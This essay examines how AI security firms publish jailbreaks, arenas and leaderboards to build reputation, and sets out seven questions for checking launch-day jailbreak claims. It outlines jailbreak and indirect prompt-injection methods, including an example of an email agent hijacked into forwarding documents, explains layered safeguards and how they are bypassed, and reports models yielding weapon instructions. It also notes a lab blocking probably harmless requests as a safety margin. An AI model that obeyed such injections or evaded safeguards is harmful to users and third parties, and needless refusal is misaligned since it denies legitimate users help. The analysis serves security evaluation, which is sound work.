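# Published Jailbreaks, Attack Competitions and Security Leaderboards as Reputation Building by AI Testing Firms

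## What testing firms publish, and the terms needed to follow it

AI testing firms are companies that clients pay to attack their AI systems and find weak points before someone hostile does. Many also sell products that protect the systems they test. The firms also attack well-known models that nobody has hired them to test, and publish the results. A typical case followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. SC World's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that at least three groups, the security companies NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX, claimed within a day to have broken the model. Two of them had got it to give instructions for a petrol bomb, and SPLX had run more than a thousand attacks and published scores. OpenAI, which reported about 5,000 hours of adversarial testing (or "red-teaming") of the model, replied in general terms that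 it was continually improving its safeguards.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards and obtain output they are meant to block.

### Announcements, arenas and leaderboards

In August 2025 the three firms published jailbreak announcements. An announcement is normally a blog post by one firm about one model, published as close to the model's launch as the firm can manage. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), which appeared the day after the launch, is typical. It gives a short account of the attacks, a table of scores, a comparison with an older model and a verdict ("Not Enterprise-Ready by Default"), then lists the firm's products and offers a free scan. Tenable closed its post by recommending its product for controlling how employees use AI. The firm chooses the model, the attack and the examples it prints, so an announcement on its own establishes little more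 than that the attack worked under conditions the firm chose. The trade press does not always mention these limits. SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025) called the NeuralTrust and SPLX posts "independent" studies. The posts were independent of OpenAI, but both firms had a commercial interest in AI security.

An arena is a public platform where people compete to attack models, usually for prizes. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attack tools and security tests, hosted a large one for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a mailbox. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model,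 though some models were compromised far more often than others. The argument for this format is that real attackers keep changing their methods, so a model can learn to resist any fixed list of attacks and still be vulnerable to the next one. Several hundred people with a reason to win resemble real attackers more closely than a fixed list does.

A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by a security score. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched one in July 2026. Its scores use an unusual unit, the estimated cost in dollars of finding a reliable jailbreak with FAR.AI's own tools (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), puts that cost at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no such jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's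 GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if it exists, would cost more than $14,000. These results are from one week in July. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol in September, and a leaderboard needs regular updates to keep covering the models most people use.

The formats overlap. An arena gives its host a collection of successful attacks, which researchers can rerun on other models to compare scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does this with attacks from a public competition that the institute analysed jointly with Gray Swan.

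### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and looks for wording that will get the model to produce something the lab has decided not to provide. The people at risk are mostly third parties.

In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working, such as an email, a web page or a code file. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward confidential documents to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the worker may not notice. CAISI also calls this "agent hijacking", which is perhaps the clearer name.

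Labs use the shorter phrase "prompt injection" for more than this, which causes some confusion. A system card is the safety document a lab publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates "indirect" attacks from "direct" ones, in which users try to override instructions from OpenAI or an application's developer. A company that wants to give an agent access to its mailboxes should look for results on indirect attacks, while an official worried about weapons needs results on jailbreaks. Gray Swan's competition for agents tested injection and FAR.AI's leaderboard tests jailbreaks, so a model's standing in one can't be assumed to hold in the other.

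### The layers an attack may meet

A lab does not rely on the model's good behaviour alone. There may be four kinds of obstacle between a harmful request and a harmful result, and different publications test different ones.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests or, in the newer approach that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, to give whatever part of an answer is safe. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the lab or an application's developer places ahead of the user's words. It can matter a good deal. For example, SPLX gave GPT-5 an overall score of 11 with no system prompt and 57 with a basic one.

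Safeguard classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic has described a two-stage design. A probe that needs very little compute screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while working on an answer. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that examines both sides of the conversation. The design adds roughly 1% to computing costs. The threshold for blocking is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and accepts that this will annoy legitimate users.

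The last obstacle is account monitoring. The lab looks for patterns of misuse across conversations, often after the misuse has happened, and can then restrict or cut off the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that accounts the company assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of requests. Published tests rarely cover account monitoring, because a tester who wants one forbidden answer has it before anyone reviews the account.

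Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, which Timm and colleagues compare to an aircraft that can land safely with one engine out. Because the layers are separate, two parties can disagree about whether the same screenshots show a jailbreak. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it and posted screenshots of answers on sensitive topics. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that coaxing a model past its own refusals is a long-standing weakness of nearly all such models and does not disable the classifiers, which run separately. Anthropic added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5.

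Anthropic had an obvious interest in that answer, but the technical point is sound, and it applies to the labs' own figures too. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its system card without the safeguards it uses in production, and states that the section "only measures one layer of robustness". Readers need to know which layers were active to interpret a result from any publisher.

Several layers together don't guarantee safety. The UK AI Security Institute, whose report covers models released up to October 2025, found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it had tested, including some with extra layers of this kind. The layers did slow attackers down. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

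### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and uplift

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. Labs fear this kind most because the attacker doesn't have to start again with each new question. Anthropic also defines a minor jailbreak, less serious than a narrow one, which gets past the classifiers but only for the probably harmless requests inside the safety margin.

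Sources disagree about how many forbidden requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI require success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. In an earlier test of a prototype classifier system, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got answers to all ten forbidden questions. A technique that got eight answers out of ten would count as universal under FAR.AI's rule but not under Anthropic's, so "no universal jailbreak found" is a weaker claim under Anthropic's rule. Results also depend on the domain. The UK AI Security Institute often found the same model much easier to break on other subjects than on biological misuse, where labs have put in the most work.

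The danger of a jailbreak depends on its uplift as well as its breadth. Uplift is what the jailbroken answer adds to what an attacker could already get elsewhere. Anthropic also calls this "capability gain" and measures it against the tools and information available at the time. For example, a model that recites a passage from a public encyclopaedia provides no uplift, even if doing so breaks its rules.

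The dispute that took Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks in June 2026 was largely about uplift. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. It reported that several found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. By that account, the safeguards had failed but the uplift was close to nil. The account is Anthropic's own, but anyone with access to the report and the other models could repeat the comparison, which is not true of most claims about uplift.

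### Success rates and judges

These publications most often report the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. If 3 of 100 attempts succeed, the rate is 3%. Some publishers instead report the share of attacks that failed. For example, OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model. The corresponding attack success rates are 8.5% and 41%.

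Both numbers in the fraction depend on decisions the reader may not see. The 100 attempts could be 100 different requests or one request repeated 100 times. An attacker who can retry after each refusal will also succeed more often than the rate for a single try suggests.

A judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another AI model, decides whether each attempt succeeded. If one of the three successful answers in the example turns out to be confident nonsense, a strict judge rejects it and the rate falls to 2%. With large numbers of attempts nobody can read every answer, so most testers use models as judges, and they differ in how carefully they check those judges. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which covers 7,826 harmful requests, sent every apparent success to a panel of three judge models and accepted the majority verdict. Even a good judge usually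 determines only whether the model complied. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it does not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

### Who else publishes, and why

Testing firms share this field with publishers who have nothing to sell, or something different to sell.

Nonprofits such as FAR.AI use the same formats. Two months before its leaderboard came out, FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test* (2026), a report on a single Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave attack success rates of 98 to 100% in every domain. FAR.AI wants to change policy. It has written a minimum standard for safeguards, and it suggests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. Alarming results help that cause, much as they help a firm's sales.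 To its credit, FAR.AI has published its method at length, including how it calculates its costs, and says plainly that passing does not mean a model is secure.

Government institutes answer to ministers and depend on the labs in a different way. The UK AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaborations, and its trends report explicitly avoids comparing named developers, probably partly as a condition of access. The report states that one system took seven hours to break and another ten minutes, but doesn't identify either. CAISI has been more willing to name developers, at least foreign ones, and has reported that DeepSeek's models are easier to hijack than leading American models.

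Independent jailbreakers like Pliny work mainly for status among their peers. They are fast and have no obligations to the labs. They tend to publish screenshots, and outsiders can seldom tell from these how many attempts failed or which model produced the answer.

The labs also test their own models. They know their safeguards best and can test every layer, but they also choose the tests. FAR.AI complains that they usually compare a new model with its predecessor instead of with its rivals, and even that comparison can exaggerate the new model's improvement. For example, OpenAI built one of its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra from prompts that attacker models had designed to break earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that the earlier models' lower scores on the test are therefore expected.

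Perhaps for this reason, labs also like to cite an outsider. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes tests the company ran with Gray Swan, and Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Gray Swan hosts public attacks on the labs' models, and the labs' own safety documents use it as an outside measure of how good those models are.

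## What a firm gains by publishing attacks

Clients who pay for adversarial testing can seldom judge its quality. If the testers find nothing serious, the system may be sound or the testers may be weak, and the report looks much the same either way. The security technologist Bruce Schneier described this as an old problem in his industry in *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007). More than a hundred firewall products competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Buyers couldn't tell which were the most secure, so the winners were the ones that were easy to set up and didn't annoy people. Experts may do no better than other buyers. In *How Security Companies Sucker Us With Lemons*, Schneier admitted that he couldn't tell whether one encrypted memory stick was better than another, because the makers used the same algorithms and made the same claims.

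Buyers in this position look for what economists call a signal. Adam Shostack, who has written on signalling in security, describes it as a message that is easy for a high-quality provider to send and hard for anyone else. A used-car warranty is an example, because a dealer who sells bad cars soon loses money on repairs.

### A signal that most firms can send

A jailbreak of a famous model is a useful signal of a firm's skill because buyers already know the model. The firm can publish it without a client's permission, whereas paid work is hard to advertise because few clients want their weaknesses known. Such attacks are also inexpensive and quick to produce. SPLX and its rivals had theirs ready within a day of GPT-5's launch.

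But weak firms can easily publish attacks too. Sander Schulhoff, who founded HackAPrompt, an early public competition in attacking models, counts more than 2,000 automated attack systems in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* and says that nearly all of them work against any model or defence. Sam Watts (2025), then a product manager at the security company Lakera, said in *Lakera*, a talk about the company, that models seem "fundamentally vulnerable" to these attacks and that ten-year-olds are very good at them. Both men sell services in this field and have some reason to stress how weak models are, but the UK AI Security Institute, which sells nothing, also found jailbreaks in every system it tested.

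A buyer learns little about a firm's skill from one break if most firms could have broken the same model. As a made-up example, suppose half of all testing firms are skilled, and that 99% of the skilled firms and 90% of the others could break a certain model. A buyer who hears that a firm has broken it should raise their estimate of the chance that the firm is skilled from 50% to about 52%. If only 30% of the skilled firms and 3% of the others could break it, the estimate should rise to about 91%.

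Some models are probably easy to break and others hard. In July 2026, FAR.AI's testers found a reliable jailbreak of Grok 4.5 very cheaply but found none for Claude Fable 5. Breaking Grok 4.5 is therefore almost no evidence of a firm's skill, whereas breaking Fable 5 with one technique that works across a whole domain would have been impressive.

Even an impressive break is evidence only of skill at attacking. Many testing firms also sell guardrails (safeguard classifiers), and building a good one takes a different skill. Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked guardrails and other defences with methods adapted to each one, and broke them far more often than the developers' own results suggested.

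The firms may not know how good they are either. *The Market for Silver Bullets*, an essay on the economics of security, argues that sellers lack information as well as buyers. A firm that breaks a new model on the day it is released could sincerely believe that it is unusually talented, even if it is not.

### How attention becomes revenue

Press coverage is the most visible benefit, because a new OpenAI model interests far more people than a start-up's own news does. Most of the older entries in SPLX's *Press room* concern the firm's funding rounds of $2 million and $7 million. SPLX then tested new models from OpenAI and xAI, which got it into stories about those much better-known companies in TechCrunch, VentureBeat and CyberScoop. After the GPT-5 launch, for example, CyberScoop quoted the firm's verdict that the default model was "nearly unusable for enterprises".

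Schulhoff describes how such stories might lead to a sale, in an account he calls "somewhat speculative". A company's head of security keeps hearing that AI is easy to attack and contacts a vendor. The vendor runs automated attacks on the company's models. These always succeed, and the vendor then offers a guardrail to stop them.

A ranking can keep a firm in view for longer than one announcement, and it reaches buyers while they are choosing a model. The start-up CalypsoAI launched a leaderboard in February 2025. CalypsoAI's *Redefining AI Security* (2025) introduced both the leaderboard and Inference Red-Team, the new attack tool the company had used to produce the scores, so every score also advertised the tool. CalypsoAI's *Is Your Model Safe?* (2025), posted the next day, ended by inviting readers to ask how the company could protect their own applications.

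CalypsoAI's chief executive, Donnchadh Casey, said that the company's tool had broken "all the world-class GenAI models that exist today", and the trade press repeated the line. SiliconANGLE's *CalypsoAI launches cybersecurity leaderboard for AI models* (2025) also gave the scores, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet first at 96.25 and GPT-4o fourth at 75.06. By Casey's account the tool had broken both models, so his claim did not distinguish between them as the scores did.

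The security and networking company F5 later bought CalypsoAI and kept the ranking. F5's announcement in CIO Influence, *F5 Labs Sets New Standard for AI Security Benchmarking*, presents two monthly leaderboards as a complement to its new products, F5 AI Guardrails and F5 AI Red Team. Because F5 sells these products, it gains if readers conclude that every model needs extra protection. The scores may still be accurate, but a buyer should know about the products before relying on the scores.

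An arena can also bring in staff. Ayla Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming*, an article for Gray Swan, that the company has hired or contracted more than fourteen winners from its arena, some of whom now design the challenges. One, who competes as Clovis Mint, tied for the most successful attacks in a month-long contest with nearly 2,000 entrants. He became a red-team engineer at Gray Swan while keeping a job in application security at Blizzard. The company had much better evidence about him than a client usually gets about a testing firm, because it had watched him and his competitors attack the same models under the same rules.

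### Gandalf: a game that supplies data

Firms also use successful attacks to develop products. The best-documented example is Gandalf, a free online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Chief executive David Haber said in an interview with Pulse 2.0, *Lakera*, that the game came out of an internal hackathon at Lakera. The company sells a testing service, Lakera Red, and a guardrail, Lakera Guard.

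Lakera (2023) announced that the database behind Lakera Guard combined material from Gandalf with open-source data and the company's own research, and held nearly 30 million attack "data points". Players were therefore helping to build a commercial product without pay. Haber told Fortune (2024) that the game gave Lakera a unique advantage in tracking threats. The bank Citi, whose venture arm invested in the company, says in *Investing in Lakera to help protect GenAI apps from malicious prompts* that Lakera's proprietary training data, some of it from Gandalf, "truly differentiates" the guardrail from its competitors. Gray Swan similarly advertises a filter, Cygnal, trained on attacks that reliably work against the latest models, and says that its tests use attacks found by more than 23,000 researchers.

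Lakera's figures for the game are inconsistent. Lakera (2024), a press release about a $20 million funding round, gives "over 250 thousand" unique users in one paragraph and more than a million in another. It also gives the database's daily growth as "100 thousands" of new attacks, while a companion post by Lakera puts it at tens of thousands. Lakera may be counting every message that a player typed as an attack, including failures and near-copies. Attempts to extract a password also may not show how someone would hijack an email agent.

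Gandalf probably also helped Lakera find customers. Lakera says on its website that the players include security leaders from Fortune 500 companies, the people most likely to buy a guardrail. Microsoft uses the game in staff training. The investment firm Atomico, which led the 2024 funding round, writes in *Lakera* that the company became a "thought leader" partly thanks to Gandalf. These claims come from Lakera and its backers, and none of them names a client who came to the company through the game.

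### Did publicity win the clients?

In the 2024 press release, Atomico's Sasha Vidiborskiy says that more than 35% of the Fortune 100 had come to "knock on their door", and that clients choose Lakera for its easy integration, performance and low latency. Vidiborskiy was about to join Lakera's board, so he was hardly neutral. But he separates getting an enquiry from winning a contract, and publicity could matter a good deal for attracting enquiries but very little for winning contracts.

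*How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs* (McMillin, Wood and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how one customer, Dropbox, chose Lakera's product. Dropbox's engineers drew up a shortlist of open-source and commercial tools. They required software that could run on Dropbox's own machines and handle long prompts without much delay, and wanted continuing information about new attacks. They tested the candidates with a customised version of Garak, an open-source attack tool, and picked Lakera Guard because it had the lowest delay and the highest coverage. They don't mention Gandalf, although its data may have contributed to the coverage. They also don't explain how Lakera got onto the shortlist, the stage at which a famous game would have helped most. Dropbox also invested in Lakera, so it has an interest in praising the product.

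It is harder to tell whether publishing attacks helped SPLX. On 30 July 2025, SPLX (2025) reported five new Fortune 500 customers and 160% growth over the previous quarter, without saying what had grown. Its GPT-5 results came out in August, too late to have contributed. Its tests of an earlier model, GPT-4.1, made the news in April, at the start of that quarter, and may have contributed. The firm itself credits its success in "bake-offs", trials in which a buyer compares competing products directly, and claims to have won every one.

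An acquisition puts a price on a firm but doesn't show how much publicity contributed to it. The cloud security company Zscaler bought SPLX on 3 November 2025, less than three months after the GPT-5 announcement. Zscaler (2025) said it bought SPLX for its tools for finding AI systems inside a company, its automated testing and its governance features, and did not mention public jailbreaks. Chief executive Kristian Kamber's account, published by SPLX (2025), credits the platform, the team and the customers. Kamber had also once worked in sales at Zscaler, according to the notes to Kyle McNulty's (2025) interview, *SPLX*, so he may not have needed headlines to get its attention. Corporate buyers rarely list publicity among their reasons, though, so its absence from the announcements is weak evidence that it played no part.

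Lakera's sale is better evidence, at least for the value of attack data. Check Point, the Israeli security company that bought it, listed Gandalf's "80 million-plus adversarial patterns" among Lakera's strengths. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* reports that Check Point looked at more than 20 start-ups first. Its chief executive said the company chose Lakera for its precision, speed and security designed for AI.

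Both deals were part of a rush to buy AI security start-ups. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight such purchases in 18 months, for more than $2 billion in total. Forrester says the buyers wanted expert staff, a quicker route to market and early signs of interest from Fortune 500 companies, but above all did not want to be the only large vendor with nothing to offer in AI security. A competent start-up with no public profile might therefore also have found a buyer. CalypsoAI, whose leaderboard was widely reported, sold for $180 million, less than six of the other seven. Eight deals between very different companies can't isolate the effect of publicity, but they give no sign that the most publicised firms sold for more.

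Most likely, publicity leads clients to consider a firm, and trials and product features then decide the sale. Only clients' records of how they first heard of each vendor could confirm that publicity has this effect.

### What buyers and the public get

Findings published for commercial reasons can still be useful. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no safety report because it didn't consider the model a frontier model. SPLX said it wanted to fill the gap. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* describes how the firm built a financial-advice chatbot and gave GPT-4.1 the same standing instructions it had used with the older GPT-4o. In more than 1,000 simulated tests, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow misuse. Adding OpenAI's prompting advice to the old instructions didn't solve the problem. Writing new instructions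 from scratch worked better but took the team four to five hours.

A company about to swap one model for the other could act on that. Schulhoff considers nearly all research into new attacks useless, because everyone already knows that every model can fail. His objection is strong against a post that merely announces another break, but much weaker against a comparison that shows customers that an upgrade will weaken their safeguards and roughly how much work the repair will take.

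Lakera has also released several sets of Gandalf attacks for other researchers to use. The largest has about 423,000 entries, roughly half a percent of the 80 million patterns that Check Point advertised, so Lakera has kept most of its commercial advantage.

### Vendors as critics of one another

Competitors have the expertise and the incentive to expose weak sales claims. Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* (August 2026) criticizes vendors who advertise full coverage of OWASP's Top 10 or MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of security risks and attack techniques. Gray Swan argues that coverage of a list reveals little about a particular client's system, because a customer-service bot and a coding agent that can delete files face different dangers. It says vendors should begin by asking what the agent can do. It also objects to vendors who test a model with attacks generated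 by the same model, because attacker and target then share blind spots.

These points are sensible, but Gray Swan has a commercial interest in making them. The article ends by recommending the firm's own arena, attack agent and runtime defences as the "antidote". It also undercuts some of the firm's publicity, because it says "Can somebody jailbreak this?" is the wrong question for a client to ask, then cites as a credential that the arena's attackers have never failed to break the latest models.

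Another vendor, Mindgard, warns in *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* that guardrail accuracy figures of 95 to 98% often come from vendor-supplied benchmarks full of well-known, obvious attacks. Mindgard sells guardrail testing, so it too benefits when buyers doubt those figures. But the warning applies to claims like Check Point's that Lakera has a detection rate above 98%. Dropbox's engineers avoided the problem by running their own tests and counting only what a tool added to the model's own defenses. If a guardrail blocked 90% of malicious prompts and the model alone stopped 85%, they credited the guardrail with a gain of five percentage points.

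## How to check a claim that a new model was broken at launch

A check should start with the firm's own post, because figures change as other people repeat them. SPLX gave GPT-5 an overall score of 11 when the model ran without a system prompt. iHLS's *Security Testing Reveals Major Vulnerabilities in GPT-5’s Default Configuration* turned this score into a claim that the model was "vulnerable to 89%" of the prompts, a figure that doesn't appear in SPLX's post. UNU, the United Nations University, wrote that GPT-5 failed 43% of the business tests, but 43 was its score, and higher scores are better. An international log of AI incidents recorded NeuralTrust's single success as OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), with an AI-generated summary.

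A reader can work through seven questions with the original post open. The order matters a little, since a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

### 1. Which system did the firm test?

A lab may offer the same model in several forms, sometimes under different names. Programmers use a developer interface, where they supply their own system prompt or none, while the public uses an app that already includes the lab's instructions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An answer that would be a jailbreak of Fable could therefore be intended behaviour for Mythos.

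NeuralTrust's post *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025) names the model as "gpt-5-chat" but doesn't describe the safeguards around it. Tenable doesn't name the interface, though its single reference to "ChatGPT-5" suggests the consumer app.

SPLX was clearer about its set-up. It tested GPT-5 with no system prompt, with a basic one, and with one strengthened by its own "Prompt Hardening" product. Its verdict, "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box", applies to the test with no system prompt. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) explained this, but SecurityWeek's headline, *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise*, left out "out of the box". A company building a customer-service bot would normally write at least some instructions for it, so the test with a basic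 prompt is closer to what most buyers would run.

SPLX is unclear about who wrote the basic prompt. It describes the prompt in one place as "a minimal, generic safety instruction layer" and in another as "OpenAI's internal prompt layer". If SPLX wrote the prompt itself, the score of 57 doesn't measure anything OpenAI ships.

### 2. What did the firm obtain, and was it already public?

NeuralTrust and Tenable both obtained instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, which SecurityWeek calls a common test to prove a jailbreak. The test is convenient because readers recognise at once that the model should have refused. But people have known how to make Molotov cocktails for generations, so the instructions give an attacker almost no new ability. Tenable calls the weapon "an explosive" in its opening paragraph, which sounds worse, and identifies it only later.

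SPLX's scores cover much more than dangerous information. One of the four categories, "business alignment", includes whether a chatbot stays on topic and avoids promoting a competitor. GPT-5 scored 1.74 in this category without a system prompt, which is mostly a problem for the company running the chatbot.

Other launch claims concern much more dangerous material. AIM Intelligence, a South Korean start-up that tests AI systems, claimed to have broken Google's Gemini 3 Pro in five minutes. Android Authority reported that the model then produced detailed instructions for creating the smallpox virus. It is important to check whether the instructions were correct, because a model can produce pages of convincing but useless biology. Gizbot was right to discuss the consequences only "if the jailbreak claims hold true".

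### 3. How many tries, on how many requests?

Jordà reports one objective and one "successful instance", and calls the results "qualitative". Tenable reports one conversation of four questions. Neither says how many conversations failed first, so the underlying success rate could be almost anything.

SC Media's *AI jailbreak method tricks LLMs into poisoning their own context* describes NeuralTrust's earlier tests of the same technique, Echo Chamber, on older OpenAI and Google models. The technique succeeded more than 90% of the time for hate speech and violence, but only a little over 40% of the time for illegal activity. A petrol-bomb recipe might belong in either category. NeuralTrust published no comparable rate for GPT-5 at launch.

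SPLX ran more than 1,000 attacks on each set-up, which is far better, but it doesn't say how many attacks were in each category or whether it repeated any.

Claims about speed need similar care. NeuralTrust already had its technique when GPT-5 came out, so "within 24 hours" measures how quickly the firm applied a finished method. AIM's five minutes may also leave out preparation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures expert effort instead. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute's testers took five hours to unlock biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, a category that includes petrol bomb instructions.

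This helps to explain how OpenAI could spend about 5,000 hours on red-teaming GPT-5 and still see it broken in a day. Readers can't tell from the hours alone which requests the testers tried or how many attacks still worked at the end. Davies also said that AISI had worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 to find, report and fix attacks. He distinguished these attacks from one-off bad answers, and described a serious jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information. None of the launch posts demonstrated such a jailbreak of GPT-5.

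### 4. Who judged success?

NeuralTrust and Tenable judged their own results. This is a minor weakness when the model was asked how to make a petrol bomb, because most readers could recognise a correct recipe. Tenable published screenshots of the conversation. NeuralTrust removed the operational details, which was the responsible choice but means readers have to trust the firm's description.

SPLX doesn't identify its judge or define its scores. The trade press mostly treated the scores as percentages of attacks resisted. That may be right, but not if some failures counted for more than others.

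Neither the testing firm nor an ordinary reader is a good judge of whether instructions for specialised weapons work. According to Cawley (2026), in *Google Gemini and Grok handed BBC bomb-making tips*, the BBC tested chatbots including Gemini and Grok, and licensed bomb-making experts confirmed that the instructions worked. That is stronger evidence of danger than a screenshot, whatever the success rate was. A testing firm without such experts could still say that the model complied but that the firm hadn't checked whether the instructions were accurate.

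### 5. Did an older or rival model take the same test?

Without a comparison, a reader can't tell whether the new model is worse than the one it replaces. NeuralTrust and Tenable offered none in their GPT-5 posts. SPLX ran the same tests on GPT-4o, with these results:

| System prompt | GPT-5 overall | GPT-4o overall | GPT-5 security | GPT-4o security |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11 | 29 | 2.26 | 81.95 |
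| Basic | 57 | 81 | 43.27 | 52.37 |
| Hardened by SPLX | 55 | 97 | 55.40 | 94.40 |

The press usually gives the last row as 55% against 97%. SPLX published comparisons of the two models in nine categories, and GPT-5 scored lower in eight. A more capable model could plausibly be easier to break. Davies found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation.

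Some of the numbers are odd, though. Adding a basic safety prompt to GPT-4o lowered its security score by almost 30 points. With the hardened prompt, GPT-5's overall score fell from 57 to 55, although only its safety score fell, by less than six points. Its security and business alignment scores rose, and its trustworthiness score stayed at 100. SPLX doesn't give the weights, but if the overall score is a fixed weighted average, safety must make up at least about 70% of it. A buyer who cares mainly about prompt injection can ignore the overall score and read the security column.

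The comparison may also favor the older model. CyberScoop reported that many of the weaknesses researchers found in GPT-5 were ones that labs had already patched in older models. If SPLX's collection of attacks contained many of these, GPT-4o had an advantage. SPLX may also have developed its hardening product on older models. Neither possibility would make the comparison wrong for a customer choosing between the two in August 2025, but the gap might have closed within months.

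### 6. Can anyone repeat it?

Tenable's test was the easiest to repeat because the screenshots showed the whole conversation. But Tenable noted that OpenAI was already making fixes, so the same prompts may have soon stopped working. A later failure to reproduce the result wouldn't prove that the original was false. A careful post records the exact model version and test date.

NeuralTrust described its method in outline, and five months later its researchers published a paper on it, *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers can use a paper like this to test the general method, even if they can't recreate the particular conversation.

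SPLX's scores of 55 and 97 are the hardest to check. Nobody outside the firm could reproduce them, because SPLX published only one example out of more than a thousand attacks, and CyberInsider notes that the hardened prompt came from a proprietary engine.

A firm has good reasons not to publish a thousand working attacks, but it can release its testing software, its scoring rules and the number of requests in each category, and let a trusted outsider see the rest. The AI Security Lab at the research institute AI4I did part of this for the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The full paper, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), names the open-source attack toolkit.

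An unchecked claim can also be used to support another. AIM Intelligence's announcement in CIO Influence that it had broken Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 called this the "second major AI safety failure" the firm had reported in recent weeks, citing the five-minute break of Gemini 3 Pro as the first. Both claims need checking, and the first adds little to the credibility of the second.

### 7. What does the publisher sell?

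A firm's commercial interest is a reason to judge its finding separately from its recommendation. Tenable presented its four-question conversation as further evidence that products like its Tenable AI Exposure were "vitally important". Jordà concluded that "a proper red teaming and AI gateway" could mitigate the attack, and NeuralTrust sells both. SPLX called a protection layer like its Guardrails "indispensable". None of the three firms' posts reports a test of the attack with the recommended protection switched on.

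SPLX tested its prompt hardening and said it "brings GPT-5 to enterprise-grade safety levels". But in SPLX's own table, the hardened model scored two points lower overall than the model with the basic prompt.

### What the GPT-5 claims establish

NeuralTrust and Tenable each got GPT-5 to describe how to make a well-known weapon almost immediately after the model's release. Their results disprove the idea that OpenAI's new training method had ended such attacks. The posts don't establish how often the attacks worked, and they provide no evidence about whether someone could have obtained help with a biological weapon.

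SPLX's post is more useful to a buyer, despite the gaps in its method. A company about to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 had good reason to rerun its own security tests first, and to expect that its old system prompt might not be enough. The post is weak evidence that GPT-5 was "nearly unusable", because the same model scored 57 once it had some instructions. SPLX published too little about the failures for a reader to judge whether 57 is acceptable.

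### Pliny the Liberator and Claude Fable 5

The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 is harder to settle, because the public saw only selected evidence from one side and none from the other. Within days of the launch, Pliny announced that he had broken the model. According to SecurityWeek, he said he had used "multi-agent" prompting methods to obtain useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. He published screenshots and what he said was the model's internal system prompt.

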